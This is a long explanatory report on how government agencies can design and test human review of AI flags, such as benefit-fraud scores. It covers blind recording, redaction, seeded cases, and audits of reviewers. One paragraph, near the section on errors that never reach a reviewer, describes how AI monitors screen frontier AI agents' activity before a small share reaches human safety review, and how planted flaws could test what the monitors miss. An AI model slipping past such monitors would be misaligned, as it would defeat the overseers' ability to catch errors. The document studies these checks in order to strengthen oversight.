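Recording an answer before seeing the AI's output can also make people cling to that answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, which matters for agencies with a backlog. But recording an answer first protects against automation bias, not the reviewer's own prejudice. If an officer distrusts foreigners, that distrust will affect the answer she records before seeing the AI's score.

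If an officer gives her own answer before seeing the AI's output, the system should produce that output without knowing her answer. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a study of a court in Shenzhen where judges decided on an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. Using the AI this way made it harder for them to notice a mistake.

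Forensic science has developed a more detailed version of this approach. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in ordinary casework. The examiners did not recognise the prints, and the researchers told them that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one again declared a match.

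Dror and others recommend "sequential unmasking". An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She then receives any other information she needs, but never irrelevant information such as a confession. She logs every change of mind. Most of the research behind this procedure demonstrates the bias it is meant to prevent, and much less of it tests how well the procedure works in busy laboratories.

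The order of information also affects how people review machine matches. In a 2012 experiment, Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners lists of candidates from a computer search and changed the order of the candidates. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list and missed more true matches further down. A police officer who checks face matches might therefore describe the face in the camera image first, then see the candidates in random order without their scores.

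A fraud flag is harder to hide, because an officer who receives only flagged files already knows that any file she opens was flagged. An agency can mix in unflagged files, but adding one for every flagged file doubles the work.

### Hiding what the reviewer may not use

Removing details such as surnames from a file prevents reviewers from reacting to them. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) describes software that removed racial information from case descriptions before prosecutors in a large American district attorney's office decided whether to bring charges. People who read the edited descriptions had difficulty guessing a suspect's race. Charging rates barely changed, but the researchers had found little evidence of racial bias in that office beforehand. The study therefore shows that prosecutors can work with redacted files, but not how much redaction would help in a biased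 office.

Redacting identifying details can harm the groups it is meant to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a French experiment in which employers who received anonymous applications became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The firms had volunteered, and may previously have made allowances for, say, a gap in a minority candidate's career, which they could not do once applications were anonymous. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County likewise used what they knew about families to narrow a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations.

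Redaction is also limited because a file without a nationality may still contain proxies for it, such as a birthplace, a language, a neighbourhood or the name of a school. Details of this kind skewed the Dutch student-grant checks. Removing them all is rarely possible, because the officer may need some of them to make the decision. For example, an officer needs the address if a benefit depends on residence, and has to see two faces to compare them.

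The agency should remove any information the legal test doesn't require from what the officer sees. If only one condition of the test requires a piece of information, the officer should see it only when they reach that condition. The agency should keep the removed data elsewhere, because it needs the data to check whether its decisions differ by ethnicity or sex.

### Reasons for agreeing and criteria for overriding

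An agency can ask officers for a reason of similar length whether they accept or reject the AI output, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. The best evidence for this change is indirect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than others. The experiment tested accountability in general, not written reasons for agreeing, so it offers limited support for this change.

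Written reasons may also become a formality if officers paste in the same sentence each time or have a language model write something more elaborate. Written reasons can hide what decided the case, as they seem to have done in the war-crimes experiment. A short reason that names one condition and the document that proves it is harder to fake than a page of general argument.

Written criteria for overrides specify in advance which facts justify an officer's departure from the AI output. They should make selective adherence harder, because the same facts then count for every claimant. Kentucky's bail system shows the danger of leaving the criteria open. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Albright's research, that judges there overrode lenient recommendations in favour of harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than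 for comparable white defendants.

Committing to criteria before seeing a case can reduce bias. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to choose between a male and a female applicant for police chief, one with street experience and the other with more formal education. Participants tended to give more weight to whichever strength the man had. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. The participants were members of the public making a hiring decision, but a benefits officer could redefine "good cause" in the same way.

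Long lists of criteria cause problems too. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier article by Ho on restaurant grading, cites research that found detailed, complex criteria made nursing-home inspectors less consistent. In the United States, these inspectors had to enforce over a thousand regulations, by one count, and completely forgot some of them. Criteria also fail if staff don't understand them. The King's Fund (2025), a British health charity, heard that some staff at England's care regulator were unclear how their assessment framework was supposed to work. No list can cover every way a machine can go wrong, so it also needs an "other reasons" option that reviewers can use if a colleague agrees.

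### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation should help a reviewer catch an error by showing what the AI relied on. If the reason given for the fraud flag were "no declaration by 15 March", an officer with a declaration dated 24 March would see at once why the score was out of date. Many explanations don't allow this check because they list influential factors or highlight words, and they make the recommendation look more convincing. In experiments with text classifiers, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations did not increase Dutch police officers' trust in a mock AI system.

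Displaying the system's uncertainty in each case lets the reviewer spend her time on the doubtful ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model that predicted incomes, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The participants and the model tended to do poorly on the same cases, so participants had little to add when the model was unsure. An officer who can check a dated document has more to add in such cases.

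The effect of such a display also depends on how much reviewers respond to the score. Lee and colleagues tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of about equal accuracy that placed over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the scale, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read each application as a whole, and no one was automatically admitted or excluded because of a score, so a warning about uncertainty would have changed little. A fraud score has more influence because it determines which files an officer opens.

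Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges who use language models should see several answers side by side, with the differences highlighted, because a single fluent answer hides how much the model's output varies. This seems a good idea for draft decisions, but their essay doesn't test it on judges. If a model made the same legal mistake in every answer, the consistency could also falsely reassure the judge.

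### Training and warnings

A general warning about bias is the easiest measure to add and one of the least reliable. In the European hiring and lending experiment, the biased AI still changed who got jobs and loans despite a warning. In the American résumé experiment, taking a test of their own racial associations had at most a modest effect on participants' choices.

Longer training has better support. Thomann, James and Deruelle, in *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination*, searched 16,619 records and found 53 studies of measures meant to reduce discrimination by officials. They conclude that anti-bias training works reliably, as do outreach to clients and employing staff who share clients' backgrounds. They warn that the effects depend on context and that nobody quite knows why the measures work. Some of the studies measured attitudes, and a change in attitude doesn't always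 change behaviour. Journals are also more likely to publish successful results.

Showing people specific evidence about their own decisions may reduce bias more than a general lesson. Pope, Price and Wolfers, in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), studied professional basketball referees, who apply written rules under time pressure. An earlier study had found that referees called relatively more fouls against players of another race, and newspapers reported it widely in May 2007. The bias persisted until that coverage and disappeared afterwards. Few officials will receive such publicity, but an agency can show its officers how their own decisions differ between groups.

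### Time and caseload

A tired or hurried officer is less able to check a flag against the evidence. Some of the best evidence for this comes from food inspections. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of thousands of inspections, found that inspectors became less thorough over the course of the day. They also cited more violations after visiting a business that had done badly, even though its failings were unrelated to conditions at the next one.

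Food Safety Magazine reports the researchers' estimate that inspectors could cite 9.9 per cent more violations if their attention did not decline during the day and if the extra strictness that carries over from one business to the next were doubled. The carry-over may help inspectors catch more dirty kitchens, but it is still a legally irrelevant influence. A fair agency would want to remove both effects, even if it then found fewer violations.

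None of these researchers tested a maximum caseload, and no good evidence supports any particular number of files per day. A limit also fails if managers keep rewarding speed. Ho and Sherman found that measuring and paying for performance worsens the conflict between quantity and quality. A very low limit also harms claimants, who wait longer for their money.

### One procedure for a flagged file

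The best-supported measures can be combined into one procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The flag for undeclared income, with its score of 91 and its declaration on day 21, shows how the procedure would work.

1. Before any files arrive, the agency writes down the conditions, the standard of proof, and the facts that justify an override. For this flag, the conditions are that the claimant received earnings and did not declare them by day 30. *Tested on enforcement staff* in King County, but only as part of the peer-review package.

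2. A clerk or a program removes the claimant's name, nationality and family details, since neither condition requires them. *Tried on enforcement staff* by American prosecutors, who could work with redacted files but had shown little bias to remove.

3. The officer opens the file without the score and records a finding and its evidence for each condition. She enters a payment on 3 March, a declaration on 24 March and an interval of 21 days, and finds no breach. Unflagged files in her queue keep her from assuming that the machine suspects everyone. *Tested only elsewhere*, with separate legal questions for lay people and early answers from volunteers and veterinary radiologists.

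4. The system shows her the score, the date of the data behind it and the fact on which it relied. She may change a finding only if she names the document that changed her mind. *Tested only elsewhere*, and not as a complete step. The idea comes from forensic science.

5. She gives one reason, tied to a condition, whether she agrees with the flag or rejects it. Here she writes that the claimant declared the payment within 30 days. *Tested only elsewhere*, through students' accountability for their accuracy in a flight simulation.

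6. For a random sample of files, a second officer goes through the same steps without seeing the first officer's answers, and the two compare their findings before the agency acts. *Tested on enforcement staff* in King County, though on restaurant inspections and without an AI.

7. The officers meet regularly to discuss the conditions on which they disagreed most, and the agency rewrites unclear guidance. It does not turn their disagreements into a score for each officer or a published accuracy rate, given what happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. *Tested on enforcement staff* in King County, again as part of the package.

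8. Managers time these steps on ordinary files and set the caseload accordingly, with the hardest files early in the day. *Not tested as a measure anywhere in this research*, although food inspectors' records show that attention declines as the day goes on.

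## How can an agency tell whether its reviewers apply the law?

An agency that adopts this procedure still has to check whether it works. It can most easily measure how often reviewers agree with the AI and how often they override it, but neither figure shows whether they apply the legal test.

### Agreement and override rates

Suppose an AI flags 100 claims and 10 of the flags are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and confirms the other 90. A second reviewer rejects 10 flags at random. On average, she rejects one wrong flag, confirms the other nine wrong ones, and clears nine people who did break the rule. Both reviewers agree with the AI 90 per cent of the time.

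The right agreement rate also depends on how accurate the AI is. If one flag in 100 is wrong, a reviewer should agree 99 per cent of the time. If 40 are wrong, a reviewer who agrees that often approves at least 39 of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides an AI that sometimes errs is not really reviewing it. But if 10 flags in 100 are wrong, this comparison would not expose a reviewer who rejects 10 at random, because her override rate matches the error rate.

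A high override rate is not reassuring either. Bail judges in one American city overrode more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain, and most of those judges would have made better decisions by following it.

### When the reviewer's decision counts as the right answer

An agency can also go wrong by using its reviewers' decisions to judge the AI. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of the British model that flags risky requests for benefit advances. The assessment counts a flag as correct if staff then refused the payment. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests at about the same rate in both groups.

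That second result does not show that staff treated the groups equally. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged requests from UK nationals are fraudulent, and staff refuse exactly those 30. Suppose also that 20 of 100 flagged requests from other nationals are fraudulent, and staff refuse those 20 plus 10 honest ones. The refusal rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the assessment would find no difference.

The ministry plans to retrain the model to reduce the disparities. Its public record of the model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists the outcomes of past requests among the training data. If those outcomes include refusals by staff, a retrained model could learn the staff's mistakes.

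The ministry's design is otherwise good. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones, and they are not told the risk rating or that a model made the referral. They judged the model's high-risk requests to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. They can hardly have been following a flag they did not see, though they may have distrusted the same kinds of claimant that the model tends to flag. Reviewers for another DWP fraud algorithm receive a similar mixture and also do not see the score, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an account by the campaign group Foxglove.

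### Four tests of reviewers

An agency needs evidence that does not depend on the reviewer's own decision. Four methods can provide it, and each detects a different problem.

| Method | What the agency does | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Hides files with known answers among ordinary work | Failure to catch wrong flags or confirm right ones | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
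| Paired files | Gives different reviewers versions that differ only in a legally irrelevant factor | Reviewer bias about that factor | Other biases, and mistakes that affect both versions |
| Noise audit | Has several reviewers decide the same file separately | Noise and differences in strictness | Errors and prejudices that reviewers share |
| Blind re-decision | Has a legal panel decide a random sample of real files afresh | Wrong decisions in either direction | Facts that are missing from the file |

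Seeded cases work only if reviewers can't recognise them. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, began adding made-up samples to its analysts' ordinary work to test them without their knowledge. According to CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre, the laboratory aims for test samples to equal 5 per cent of each section's output from the previous year. Test samples are difficult but possible to disguise. Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 they completed between 2015 and 2018.

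A benefits agency could plant a file with a score of 91 and a declaration on day 21, which a reviewer should clear, but it also needs files in which the flag is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of a problem from everything else. Researchers who study such tasks count correct detections and false alarms separately. An officer who rejects 80 per cent of wrong flags and 5 per cent of right ones can tell them apart. If the officer also rejected 70 per cent of the right ones, the 80 per cent would mostly reflect a tendency to reject any flag.

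Seeded cases can also show which step of a review fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked software with hidden defects, such as a program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only 35 of their 71 attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and even then they sometimes missed it. An agency could record whether an officer opened the declaration, noticed its date and applied the 30-day limit.

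The results for one officer will be imprecise. If she decides 2,000 files a year, a 5 per cent target gives 100 seeded cases, of which perhaps 50 have wrong flags. If she catches 40 of those, her detection rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing offices or kinds of error than for ranking individuals.

**Paired files** use the same design as the experiments on judges with likeable and unlikeable litigants. The agency creates two versions of a file that differ only in, for example, a surname, and randomly assigns each officer one version. It does not need to know the correct answer, because the surname should not affect it. This makes the method especially useful when the law is unclear.

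The method needs many decisions, however. An agency needs about 880 decisions on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between clearance rates of 12 and 8 per cent. It needs fewer for borderline files, where irrelevant factors probably have more influence. About 170 decisions on each version would be enough to detect a difference between 50 and 35 per cent.

**A noise audit** measures how much the result depends on which officer reviews the file. If 5 of 20 officers find a breach in the same file, two officers chosen at random will disagree 39 per cent of the time. The problem is a difference in strictness if the same few officers find breaches in file after file, but the rule itself may be unclear if the officers who find breaches change from file to file.

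Some agencies resist this kind of comparison. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reported that the Board of Veterans' Appeals did not assess whether its judges' decisions were consistent. The Board disagreed with the audit office's recommendation to study consistency.

**Blind re-decision** resembles the Houston laboratory's blind verification, in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing the first analyst's finding. The legal panel should not see the AI output, the reviewer's decision or her reasons. Otherwise it may consider only whether her decision was defensible, instead of deciding the case itself.

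### One gap, two explanations

Suppose an AI has flagged 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Reviewers clear 120 people (12 per cent) in A and 80 (8 per cent) in B, a gap of 4 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain it, take the clearance rate for both groups together, which is 200 out of 2,000, or *p* = 0.10. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of this size, is

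√[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives *z* ≈ 3. If reviewers were equally likely to clear people in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur only about three times in 1,000.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but reviewer bias is not the only other one. Two quite different situations produce exactly these totals:

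| | Group A | Group B, first explanation | Group B, second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 120 | 120 | 75 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers caught | 96 (80%) | 60 (50%) | 60 (80%) |
| Wrong flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 60 | 15 |
| Right flags that reviewers cleared by mistake | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| All clearances | 120 | 80 | 80 |

Under the first explanation, the AI is wrong equally often about both groups, but reviewers catch far fewer of its errors in group B. They miss the AI's errors about 60 innocent people in that group, compared with 24 in group A. Under the second explanation, the AI makes fewer errors about group B, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in both groups.

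If the agency told reviewers to clear equal numbers in each group, they would have to clear 40 more people in group B. Under the second explanation, only 15 innocent people in that group remain uncleared, so at least 25 of the new clearances would be mistakes.

Of the four methods, only blind re-decision can show which explanation is true of these files. Seeded cases or paired files might show that reviewers do worse with group B, but neither these methods nor a noise audit would show how many of the real flags were wrong.

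The panel must re-decide confirmed flags as well as overrides. If it looked only at the 80 overrides in group B, it would find 60 correct and 20 mistaken under either explanation. In a random sample of 300 of the 920 confirmed flags, it would find about 20 wrong under the first explanation and about 5 under the second.

### When the lawyers disagree

The example assumes that the panel knows the correct answer. Legally trained people often disagree about vague conditions, as the hate-speech studies found, so the agency has to decide what counts as an error.

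The Board of Veterans' Appeals defined error very narrowly. Curda explains that its quality reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion, so they looked only for "undebatable" errors. The Board checked about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points, but a large sample cannot make up for a definition that leaves out most arguable mistakes. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that when veterans appealed decisions in which quality reviewers had found no error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This shows how much the Board's standard differed from the court's, but it is not the error rate for all decisions, since veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

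If an agency uses a simple majority vote to set the correct answer, it treats an answer that two of three lawyers support as certain and marks a reviewer wrong for agreeing with the third. A better method is to have three lawyers decide each file independently and to report results separately for unanimous and split files.

Suppose a panel agrees unanimously on 160 of 200 files, and the reviewers' decisions match the panel's in 152 of those. On the 40 files that split the panel, the reviewers match the majority in 24. The reviewers score 95 per cent on the unanimous files but only 88 per cent on all 200. If the agency published only the first figure, it would leave out the files on which people most need guidance.

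In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found the same effect when she tested GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on 1,200 questions to British prime ministers. The model sorted the questions by topic under eight setups. Its accuracy, measured against human coders, was 69.6 per cent under the standard setup. It rose to 79.0 per cent when Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, although no answer had changed.

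Unanimous answers can also be wrong. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. A panel of the agency's own lawyers may likewise share a mistaken reading of the law, so it should include someone from outside the agency and revise its answers when a court decides the point.

Some legal questions have no agreed answer to test reviewers against. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives the example of fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Paired files are useful here because lawyers who disagree about what a fair overall clearance rate would be may still agree that a surname should not change the result.

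### Outcomes that nobody observes

A reviewer's decision can prevent later events from showing whether she or the AI was right. If she clears a flag, the agency usually closes the file, and nobody finds out whether there was a breach. If she refuses a payment, the claimant may give up. The court studies had the same problem, because nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

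The DWP told Parliament that its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from roughly 7,000 requests that staff rejected. This figure counts rejections as savings, but an honest claimant who gave up after a refusal would look the same in the records as a fraudster stopped by it.

An agency can learn only a little about its reviewers' accuracy from appeals. Suppose reviewers refuse 1,000 requests, 50 claimants appeal and 25 win. At least 25 refusals were wrong, but nobody has checked the 950 that were not appealed. The error rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent.

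An agency can get some evidence of whether its reviewers apply the law by reserving a random set of cases for staff to decide manually. Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose this method, which they call "prospective benchmarking", in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. The agency can compare the manual decisions with the machine's outputs, including in cases the machine would not have flagged. Since the staff may be biased too, a legal panel should re-decide some of the manual cases.

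The agency can also investigate a random sample of cleared flags more thoroughly, for example by asking an employer to confirm a payment date. A benefit breach is easier to check this way than a prediction that someone will reoffend, because it concerns something that has already happened. But these checks intrude on people a reviewer has just cleared, so the sample should be small, and the agency should start with records it already holds.

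### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Reviewers can't correct outputs they never see. Yorke tested a simple rule of the kind an agency might use to send uncertain outputs to a person. The rule flagged any answer the model scored below 0.99. With the same model and threshold, the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent across the eight setups.

Under the standard setup, the rule flagged 36 per cent of the answers, including about two-thirds of those that differed from the human coding. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged only about 11 of 1,200 answers, although about 378 differed from the human coding. Reviewers who checked only the flagged answers could have corrected at most 3 per cent of those errors, even if they made no mistakes.

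This contrast partly reflects how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point before its final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. The result shows that a small technical choice can leave reviewers with almost nothing to review, but not that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke did not test the reviewers.

The same problem arises on a larger scale at the companies that develop AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Other AI systems monitor the activity and pass on what looks suspicious. The paper found no published test of how well the human reviewers perform. It proposes planting flaws across all the agents' activity and measuring the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

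A benefits agency could do the same by planting claims with undeclared income before the AI sorts them. If the AI flags 60 per cent of these claims and reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the flags, the agency finds only 54 per cent of the breaches. Planting claims only in the reviewers' queue would overstate this rate as 90 per cent.

### Checklists and tests under Article 14

Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government, argues in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity, that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. Langer and colleagues consider what that evidence might be under the AI Act's article on human oversight. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check, for example, whether the reviewer knows about her tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button.

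The reviewer described earlier, who saw a score of 91 and confirmed the flag, could satisfy every item. She may have attended the course, remember what automation bias is, and know how to reject a flag. Langer and colleagues likewise warn that a checklist may lead auditors to assume compliance without establishing that oversight works.

Canada's immigration department uses a tool that sorts applications by fixed rules, without AI (IRCC, 2023). The department trains officers not to let the sorting influence them, and its manual states that the categories do not indicate a client's risk. These measures would satisfy a checklist, but they are weak evidence that officers apply the law. The department also monitors whether officers make the same positive decisions on eligibility. This is stronger evidence, though agreement alone would not prove those decisions right.

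Researchers can also test the reviewers directly. Langer and colleagues suggest having staff monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Experiments can also compare different explanations or working conditions. These tests require specialists, and the results may not apply to another office. It is also unclear how often an agency should repeat them, or whether it should do so after an update to the AI or a change of staff.

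Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, followed by an empirical test if the results are unclear. But a fully ticked checklist looks clear even when reviewers confirm every AI output, so the agency might not run the test when it is needed. Testing at fixed intervals and after every major update would be safer, and a small agency could start with a few dozen seeded cases.

The agency should also set its pass mark before it sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the "best possible" one. Existing guidance leaves room for this. The 37 British and EU policy documents Yorke examined call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. One British framework's illustrative threshold is that reviewers should find more than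 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. This tests the AI by the reviewers' opinion of it, so uncritical reviewers would help a poor system to pass.

A pass mark for the reviewers would have to cover both kinds of mistake and be applied to each group separately. An agency might require reviewers to catch at least 80 per cent of wrong flags and clear no more than 3 per cent of right ones. In the worked example, the reviewers would meet both limits for group A. For group B, they would meet both under the second explanation but fail under the first, because they caught only half of the wrong flags.

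## Should a person do the review at all?

An agency that tests its reviewers may find that they catch only half of the AI's wrong flags. It could then train them better or give them more time, or it could conclude that having a person check each file is the wrong safeguard. Some researchers and financial regulators have moved towards that view.

### A person who listens and answers

An authority owes someone a fair process before it fines her or stops her benefits. She should be able to tell her side, and whoever decides should consider her circumstances and answer for the result. This holds even if a model would make fewer mistakes than a person, because a claimant who lost her benefits could still fairly complain that nobody had listened to her.

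Listening to people also brings out facts. In the benefit scheme with an exception for "good cause", a claimant may have missed the day-30 deadline because a violent partner hid her post. Payroll data would not contain this, and she might mention it only when an officer asks why she was late.

Officials need some room for cases that nobody foresaw, too. As *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* explains, people who apply public policy to individuals must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's situation, and these aims conflict. An algorithm follows rules fixed beforehand and can't adapt to a new situation by itself. Ben Green, the article's author, cites the philosophical argument that individual justice therefore requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. (He also cites a warning against giving people a general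 right to a human decision.)

Eric Posner, who has tested language models as judges, expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, but he wants a person to decide close cases. In an April 2026 lecture, he asked for "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One of his worries is that a model's plausible legal arguments may not be what led to its answer.

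People have the same failing, as the judges' written reasons in the war-crimes experiment suggest. But a tribunal can question an official about her reasons, and her employer can discipline her if she lied, whereas nobody can discipline a model.

This is a good argument for an officer who speaks to the claimant, or at least reads her reply, before the agency acts. It is much weaker for an officer who confirms flags from a file without contacting anyone, because that claimant has had no hearing either. A right to ask for a person afterwards is also a poor substitute. Green points out that a remedy can take a long time, and a hearing months later does little for a claimant who can't pay her rent now. Green also notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to use such a right.

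The argument also does not require a person to review every decision. People do not need a hearing before an agency pays them what they asked for. An agency could therefore let a program clear flags by itself and require an officer's review only before the agency takes something away. The agency would have to check a sample of the cleared files, since the program might clear people who broke the rule.

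### Evidence before use

Green accepts that human judgement matters but argues that oversight rules don't secure it. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. He finds two faults in these policies.

One argument against human review is that people mostly can't do what the rules expect. In London, for example, police officers who checked live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green's conclusion is too sweeping to fit some later evidence. In one case, child-protection staff halved the racial gap that their tool would have produced alone. But those staff had information the tool lacked, and many reviewers have no such extra information.

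A reviewer's presence also makes a bad system easier to defend. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, was imperfect, but let judges use it in sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. The developer of COMPAS likewise admits that the score can be wrong and encourages staff to override it. Britain's benefits ministry defended its advances model in much the same way. If the reviewers do their job badly, these defences fail, and the public is left with a flawed system that it might have rejected without the reviewers.

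Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or to leave them unsupervised. He would move the main check from the individual file to the decision to adopt the system, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, fits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, whoever reviews its outputs. The agency must also produce evidence that its form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make.

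2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

Before launching the advances model, the ministry would have had to show that staff catch wrong flags, and do so about equally often for British and foreign claimants. It could have tested this on old requests that investigators had already checked thoroughly.

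Staff may behave differently in a test than they do with a real queue and a real manager, so the best evidence comes from actual use. But Green's proposal forbids that use until the agency has evidence. The solution is probably to approve a small trial first, like the randomised trial of bail scores in Wisconsin, and to require a second approval before wider use.

The proposal may also seem to favour an agency's existing process. Officers can pick claims to investigate on a hunch without anyone's approval, although they may choose worse than the algorithm would. Green partly answers this objection by asking for evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions. To produce that evidence, the agency must measure how well its staff decide unaided, and doing so carefully might reveal problems with its old process.

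Public approval would be a weak safeguard by itself, because a majority can approve a system whose mistakes fall on a minority. The first stage therefore has to provide most of the protection.

### What happens when a model applies the law

If reviewers misjudge cases because they like or dislike the person involved, an agency might have a language model do the review instead. A model doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same reading of a rule in every office. Legal scholars have discussed computer-assisted interpretation for over a decade, according to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026).

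The best evidence for an AI reviewer comes from the experiments in which human judges performed poorly. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran describe trying, without success, to make it behave more like the judges. Among other things, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

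Posner's team also tested AI models on the car-accident cases, in which judges had to decide which state's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges were inconsistent and made some factual and legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. *Silicon Formalism*, the paper on this test, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rigid rule or the open standard. It counts every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of an open standard may be using discretion that the standard allows.

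*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to decide by justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so Posner and Saran's failure to shift GPT-4o may not extend to every model or case.

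These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may do better or fail differently. The accident cases also had settled facts and a known legal answer, so an agency can't infer from a perfect score on them how a model would handle conflicting evidence.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law so strictly makes a better judge. GPT-4o decided like the law students, which counts against it if experienced judges are better at the job than students. Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Their article on the experiment, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that AI could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable. They added in brackets that they were sceptical there were many such cases.

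Their doubt has less force in a benefits office. A judge who departs from a harsh precedent may improve the law, but nobody has given caseworkers that role. An officer who ignores the 30-day limit because she thinks it unjust exceeds her powers, so strictness is a virtue there. But the agency doesn't need a language model to check the limit, because an ordinary program can subtract one date from another. "Good cause" is harder because applying the law requires the officer to ask what is fair, and Katz and Zamir's models resembled people least on this kind of question.

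A more promising use of a language model is to find the facts in a messy file. For example, it could flag a declaration dated 24 March on page 14, and an officer could check that in seconds.

### Models as jurors

However, models do not ignore everything they should. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and needed more persuasion to convict. But they judged white defendants more harshly, and were more convinced of guilt when the complainant had reported the assault sooner. The researchers describe both as biases the models share with people.

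GPT-4o took part in both this experiment and the war-crimes appeal, so the difference in results can't be explained only by one model being biased and another not. The difference between the tasks plausibly explains it. The appeal was mainly about a legal issue, and a model trained on thousands of judgments can identify which facts courts treat as irrelevant to such an issue. A juror has to decide whom to believe, and stereotypes can pass for common sense in that decision. If this explanation is right, models are least dependable at establishing facts from disputed accounts, which is what caseworkers mostly do.

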